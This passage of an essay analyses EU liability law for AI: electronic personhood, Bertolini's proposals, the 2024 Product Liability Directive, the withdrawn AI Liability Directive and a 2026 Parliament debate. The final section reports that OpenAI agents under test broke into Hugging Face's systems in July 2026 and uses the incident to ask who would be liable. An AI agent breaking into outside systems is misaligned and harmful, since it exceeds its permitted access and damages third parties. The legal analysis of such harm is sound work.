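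The signatories disputed the premise that nobody could be held liable for the actions of autonomous, self-learning robots. They thought this view of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements", in words that Cuddy quotes. They then rejected three possible models for a robot's legal status:

- **A human being.** A robot with this status might also have human rights, which the signatories thought would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights.
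- **A company.** They objected that a company has human beings behind it to represent and direct it, as UP' Magazine reported when the letter had 220 signatories.
- **A trust.** In this arrangement, familiar from English and American law, a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit.

The human rights objection is strong against recognising robots as persons because of their nature, but it has little force against a registered fund for paying accident victims, which would not need human rights. The objection about companies is more relevant, but it depends on how the law would organise the robot. In the scheme that Bertolini and Episcopo described, people or firms would hold shares in the robot, and a legislature could require it to have human directors.

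Some academics had a more practical worry about which robots would qualify. The resolution defines autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of outside control or influence. The RENFORCE Blog article asks whether this would include the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules determine which squares on a grid stay "alive". It is also unclear how any robot could be free of outside influence when somebody had to build it. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of legal person.

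### The Expert Group's answer

The Commission had meanwhile set up an independent panel, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, to advise it on liability. In its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, the panel concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. It found that even the harm done by fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks for which an existing person or company is responsible. Where it cannot, the panel preferred new laws addressed to existing people and companies to legal personality for the technology.

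Most of the panel's other reasons concerned money. It accepted that the law could in theory create a person with only obligations, but such a person would be useless to a victim unless it also had assets. Giving the robot a fund would in effect cap liability. Victims would then try to hold the people behind the robot liable, much as creditors sometimes persuade courts to hold a company's owners liable. If the robot were instead to build up its own assets, lawmakers would have to decide how it could own property and make transactions.

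The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies illustrated this with a driverless car that is itself liable for accidents. Somebody must pay for the car's insurance or give it assets. If the money is not enough, victims have a strong incentive to pursue whoever benefits from the car. If it covers what victims would receive under existing law, making the car a legal person is "a mere formality". Supporters could gain slightly more than this suggests, because a victim might be paid the same amount faster with only one defendant to pursue. But the group also wanted the law to identify a responsible operator, the party that benefits from a system's use and controls its risks, which would give victims much the same advantage.

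The argument closely resembles section X of Bertolini's 2013 article, but this is not evidence that he influenced it. The panel's passage on personality cites Wagner, the legal scholars Ugo Pagallo and Bernhard Koch, and the open letter, among others, but not Bertolini. The panel limited its conclusion to liability and took no position on company law, such as whether an AI system could sit on a board.

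The Commission never proposed a bill on electronic personhood, so no EU institution voted one down. The Parliament had been the idea's main official sponsor, but in October 2020 it described legal personality for AI systems as unnecessary.

### Bertolini's defence of an option he does not recommend

Although Bertolini is known for arguing that robots are products, he and Episcopo criticised the Expert Group in 2021 for ruling out personhood in general terms. They agreed that rejecting personhood was probably right for many applications, but thought that a particular class of machines might still benefit from the status.

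They also accused the panel of rejecting personhood on strictly ontological grounds. This is unfair because, although the panel mentioned ethical issues in passing, it mainly asked functional questions about whether personhood would help victims and who would provide the money. It also said that there was "currently" no need for the status, which leaves room to reconsider later.

In 2022 Bertolini and Episcopo made a better case for keeping legal personhood as an option. They disagreed with Joanna Bryson and colleagues, who had called legal personality for machines "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome" in 2017, and they found the Parliament's 2020 statement too broad. The Parliament had reasoned that what AI systems do is nearly always the result of somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. Bertolini and Episcopo replied that everything a company does can also be described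 as a set of contracts between people, and this does not make company personhood useless. Personhood for an AI system might be worthwhile if it simplified legal relations, made the system and its owners easier to trace, or kept certain assets separate.

This reply shows that human involvement is not a sufficient reason to reject personhood, but not that personhood would improve the law of accidents. Bertolini and Episcopo repeat the 2013 argument that personhood would mainly cap liability. They again give software that trades on capital markets as an example of a class of machines that might benefit, because a register could show what the software may do and whom it represents.

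In his 2025 study for the Parliament, Bertolini calls the fierce criticism of the 2017 proposal "misplaced" because, he argues, the critics treated the proposal as a claim about the nature of robots when it was a technical legal device. He adds that some of them had argued that machines could be responsible, and cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote in 2004 that artificial agents could be moral agents.

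The critics had more reason for their reading than Bertolini allows. In point (f), the Parliament suggested the status for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots", and in recital AC it said that autonomy raises the question of robots' nature. If the purpose was only to organise compensation, a robot's sophistication should have mattered less than the size of likely claims and the availability of insurance. By Bertolini's own 2013 argument, autonomy should have had little to do with whether a robot got the status.

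Bertolini's 2025 recommendation is nevertheless close to the Expert Group's. He concludes that legal personality does not seem necessary to deal with civil liability for existing or reasonably foreseeable technology, and that strict liability and insurance are preferable. He leaves open whether legal personality could be useful for other purposes, such as regulating capital markets or intellectual property.

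The 2025 study also contains an error that could mislead readers about how the EU reached its position. One of its key findings is that the expert groups advising the Commission in 2019 "proposed introducing a notion of electronic personhood for AI". The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended against this in its executive summary and its eighth key finding. Bertolini knew this, since he and Episcopo had criticised the panel for that recommendation four years earlier.

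## Whether product liability is enough for AI

Once the EU had dropped electronic personhood, the argument turned to which people and companies should pay, and what a victim should have to prove. The Commission and the centre-right in the European Parliament think an updated product liability law and the AI Act are enough. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets safety requirements for AI systems, and regulators can fine companies that break them. Socialist and Green members want to revive the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal that would have helped victims prove fault. Bertolini has argued since 2020 that one clearly identified party should be strictly liable.

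### How the 1985 Directive worked in practice

Bertolini wrote in 2013 that product liability was often ineffective, for robots and ordinary products alike. His 2025 study supports this with figures from an evaluation that Ernst & Young and two other consultancies carried out for the Commission in 2018. Courts in 25 member states heard only 798 cases under the 1985 Directive between 2000 and 2016, or about two per country per year. American courts hear tens of thousands of product liability cases a year under broadly similar rules. European courts based a fifth of their judgments about defective products on other law, such as contract or a special national rule. Under the Directive, claimants won at most 60 per cent of cases, mainly because the defect and the causal link were hard to prove.

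Proof is expensive, which matters most for small claims, since nobody will pay an engineer €15,000 to recover €4,000. Bertolini expects AI to make this worse, and cites a 2017 article on autonomous vehicles as estimating that investigating an accident with an AI system takes ten to fifteen times the usual data and effort. People are also put off claiming because some losses are excluded, including damage to the defective product itself. In 2016 Italy's Court of Cassation considered a camper van worth over €70,000 that had caught fire. The owner could not recover the van's value and could at most claim for the belongings inside.

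These figures prove less than Bertolini wants them to. They leave out settlements, and he attributes much of the American litigation to class actions and higher damages. The Commission had the same evaluation in 2018 and still called the 1985 Directive "fit for purpose". None of the cases concerned advanced technology such as AI. The figures do show that many people with ordinary injuries found the law of little use, and opaque software will probably not make it easier for them to use.

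Bertolini also argues that liability law should concentrate on compensating victims, because reputation and safety regulation do more to make products safe. As part of his evidence, he says that an American law, the General Aviation Revitalization Act, shielded makers of small aircraft from product liability, and that the number of accidents was unchanged 20 years later. This is weak evidence about how carefully companies design new aircraft, because the Act protects a maker only once an aircraft is 18 years old. The study he cites, by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, found that accidents became less likely after aircraft passed that age, which is consistent with owners and pilots taking more care when they cannot sue.

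### Paying first and recovering later

In his 2020 study for the Parliament, Bertolini proposed a "risk-management approach". For each class of technology, the law would choose the party best able to identify a risk, reduce it and manage its cost, usually through insurance. That party would pay the victim regardless of fault or defect. It could spread the cost through its prices, or recover it from whoever caused the problem, by contract or in court.

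In a hypothetical case, a hotel chain's luggage robots run into 40 guests, who each lose €5,000, and proving that the navigation software was defective would cost €30,000. No guest would sue the manufacturer individually. If the hotel chain is strictly liable, it pays the guests €200,000 and then has good reason to spend €30,000 to recover that money from the manufacturer. It also has records of all 40 accidents. If it cannot prove a defect, the chain or its insurer bears the loss, and the guests keep their compensation.

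Bertolini took the idea from EU consumer law, which lets the buyer of a faulty kettle hold the shop responsible even though the shop did not make it. He wanted different rules for different kinds of AI. He thought industrial robots were already well regulated, but driverless cars needed EU legislation because so many parties might be liable for a crash. For AI used in medical diagnosis, he wanted to protect doctors from excessive litigation and suggested making the hospital or other organisation liable instead. He was also wary of compulsory insurance for new technologies, since insurers cannot easily set a price without accident data.

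This approach is simple for victims, but lawmakers would have to study each technology and pick the right party to hold liable. That difficulty may be why Bertolini later compromised. In 2020 he rejected the distinction between high-risk and low-risk AI, partly because nobody had the data to draw it. In 2025 he accepted the AI Act's high-risk category, mainly so that the liability rules would fit with the Act.

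### Operator liability in 2019 and 2020

In 2019, the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended strict liability for operators, but only for technologies that are used in public spaces and could typically cause significant harm. A driverless car has at least two possible operators. The front-end operator decides when to use it, and the back-end operator continuously provides the software and data it depends on. The group recommended holding liable whichever operator had more control over the risk. It also wanted producers to remain liable for defects, and to lose the development risk defence where they could predict that unforeseen developments might occur.

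On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution containing a complete draft regulation, prepared by the German centre-right member Axel Voss. Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable except in cases of force majeure, meaning extraordinary events outside their control. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they proved that they had taken proper care, for example by choosing a suitable system, monitoring it and installing updates. They could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

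The resolution capped an operator's strict liability at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. Everyone harmed by the same operation of the system had to share the cap. If ten passengers were each owed €1 million for injuries from a driverless bus crash, they would receive €200,000 each. Bertolini objects that a single cap cannot suit every kind of machine, because a smart-home device is unlikely to cause €2 million of harm, and that amount is far too little for a crash with several victims.

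He also criticises the resolution for making several operators jointly and severally liable, so that the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. This helps only against operators who are liable to begin with. In his example, a driver with a robotic prosthesis has an accident that could have been caused by the driver's own mistake, the prosthesis, its maintenance or the car. The maintenance company can reply that it is responsible only for maintenance, and that nobody has shown that maintenance contributed to the accident. If the law named one operator in advance and made it liable for whatever the system did, that operator could not use this defence.

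### What the 2024 Directive changes

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a revised product liability law and a separate AI Liability Directive. The product liability proposal became the 2024 Directive, which covers software whether a company sells it on a disk, inside a machine or as an online service.

This settles a dispute among lawyers about whether the 1985 Directive covered software. Bertolini's 2013 article passed over the dispute when it counted software among robots. His 2025 study acknowledges it in a footnote, but adds that AI systems can be considered things and "products of human intellect", and cites the 2013 article. But a claimant needed the software to be a product under Article 2, not just in the everyday sense. Someone harmed by a stand-alone program might therefore have lost the case before a court considered learning or defects.

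When a court decides what safety people could expect from a product, it must now consider the product's interaction with other products as well as its ability to learn. A manufacturer remains responsible for software under its control, including defects that an update introduces and defects that exist because the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary safety update. The new law abolishes the threshold for small property claims and the optional ceiling on a producer's total liability. It also lets victims recover for medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data.

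The most important changes concern evidence. Suppose an insulin pump that sets its own doses gives a patient an overdose:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's logs, while protecting trade secrets.
- If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It does the same if she shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
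- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, for example by proving that a nurse had entered the wrong weight.

Bertolini criticizes these rules for mostly codifying what national courts were already doing, with poor results. He also says that the last presumption is so vague that a generous court could make the manufacturer pay on little more than proof of injury, while a cautious one would reject the same claim. If both criticisms are right, the rules could change little in some countries and a great deal in others. He adds that a manufacturer may respond to a disclosure order with more documents than the victim can afford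 to have reviewed.

### What the 2024 Directive keeps

The victim must still prove a defect, even with a presumption to help, and the manufacturer can still use the development risk defence if nobody could have known of the defect. A manufacturer can therefore avoid paying even when its pump is found defective. Bertolini argues that this brings fault back into a law meant to impose liability without it. Neither the manufacturer nor the patient is to blame for a defect nobody could have known of, but only the manufacturer could have insured against the risk and included the premium in its price.

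Product liability still excludes damage to the defective product itself, purely financial losses, and damage to property used only for professional purposes. Bertolini thinks the first exclusion is particularly unsuitable for AI, because when a driverless car hits a guard rail, the most valuable thing damaged is often the car itself.

Bertolini also objects, less convincingly, that diagnostic software which misses a tumour may not be defective, because it performs badly but is not unsafe. Some products, however, are unsafe when they perform badly, such as a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire. Where a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7 of the 2024 Directive requires courts to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A patient whose cancer went untreated would have a good argument that this covers software sold to detect it.

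### Help with proving fault

Product liability does not cover every kind of loss, or every company that might be at fault. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applicants and ignores the supplier's instructions to monitor it, and the system wrongly rejects a well-qualified woman. Product liability does not compensate her lost wages, and it does not apply to the employer, which did not make the software. She would need to bring a fault claim under national law, if that law covers her loss, and prove that the employer was careless, that its carelessness affected the system's output, and that the output was why she did not get the job.

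The AI Liability Directive would have helped with the second of these. If she proved the breach of duty and showed that it had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output, unless the employer rebutted this. For high-risk systems, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence. The proposal left the rest to national law, including what counts as damage.

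Bertolini considers this a small benefit for a complicated law. The victim still had to prove most of her case, and she had to try to get the evidence from the defendant before a court could order its disclosure. He also expected the rules to fit badly with national ideas of fault, for instance in medical malpractice, and courts to turn to stricter national rules where they had them. He is probably right that the proposal would have helped few people with ordinary accident claims. But even modest help would have been more than the 2024 Directive gives the rejected applicant.

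### Bertolini's four options and the case for waiting

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Bertolini's second study for the Parliament, published that July before the matter was settled, compared four options.

| Option | What the EU would do | Bertolini's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withdraw the proposal and not replace it | Bad, because national rules would diverge |
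| 2 | Adopt the proposal as drafted | Worse, because national rules would still diverge and a weak EU law would block a better one |
| 3 | Turn it into a fault rule for high-risk AI, with the company having to prove that it met its obligations | An acceptable compromise |
| 4 | Turn it into strict liability for high-risk AI, with an exception for force majeure | The best option |

The study recommends holding a single operator responsible, but for options 3 and 4 it prefers to hold both the provider and the deployer responsible, each for its own activities, because the AI Act already defines these roles. The provider supplies a system under its own name, and the deployer uses one professionally. A hospital's patient would claim from the hospital, while the owner of a household robot would claim from its provider. Bertolini would also let victims recover compensation for damage to the AI system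 itself. He now opposes EU caps on compensation, which he was willing to consider in 2020.

The EU chose option 1. Bertolini thinks the 2024 Directive is not enough, and people who regret the EU's choice can cite him on that point. But he also thought the 2022 text was worse than having no such law, so his work doesn't support reviving it.

The usual reply is that new rules are premature. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee issued an opinion calling the AI Liability Directive premature and unnecessary. This objection has some merit, because evidence that the 1985 Directive disappointed victims does not show that the 2024 Directive will too. No court has yet tested the new directive's presumptions on an AI system, and Bertolini himself says that its effects need monitoring.

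Bertolini answers that if the EU waits, countries will write their own rules and then be reluctant to give them up. Germany has had a law on driverless vehicles since 2021. The 2024 Directive itself depends on national legislation, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, a victim there cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company and has to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. Bertolini's argument is a good reason for the EU to act early on products sold across borders, such as cars. It is a weaker reason to act early on AI systems that have not yet caused enough accidents to show what is wrong with the rules.

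### The European Parliament's debate of October 2026

The withdrawal came up again in a debate on global AI governance on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended it by saying that the Commission had supported the proposal but met "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments. He pointed to the AI Act and the 2024 Directive as laws that already deal with some aspects of liability. A week earlier Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous AI agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

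The parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen were divided over the withdrawal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on another planet. But Voss, also from the centre-right, called for an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

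Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects to relying on the Act because a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone, Soares reports. The Act does help victims indirectly, since a court can presume that a product was defective if it breached the Act's safety requirements. But the EU has delayed a core part of the Act, and courts cannot base that presumption on requirements that do not yet apply.

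Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why AI companies should be treated differently from the maker of a phone charger that explodes. The 2024 Directive largely resolves this for AI products on sale, because it puts software under the same rules as chargers. Stanciuc reports that she also called for a liability act that would cover testing and development as well, which is a harder problem.

### Harm during testing

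In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Product liability is poorly suited to such incidents. Under the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A victim might argue that a commercial laboratory's test qualifies, but this argument would fail if the test took place in California. Only human beings can recover losses under the Directive, so a company whose servers were attacked would have no claim even if the agent were already on sale.

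A company in that position would have to rely on national law, and would normally have to prove that the developer had been careless. The AI Liability Directive might have made it easier to link that carelessness to what the agent did, but the company would still have had to prove the carelessness first, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence.

Bertolini's strict liability rule would not clearly apply either. It makes the operator liable, meaning whoever controls an AI system and benefits from it by offering products or services, and a developer testing an unreleased model is not yet offering it to anyone. His 2025 proposal also covers only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, largely based on their intended use, and a general-purpose model in a laboratory may have no specific intended use. His reasons for strict liability still fit the case well. The developer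 chooses to run the test, is best able to contain it and expects to profit from the result, while the company whose servers the agents attack has no part in the test. A legislature that accepted those reasons could make whoever runs a test liable for the harm it causes to outsiders, even before a product reaches the market.
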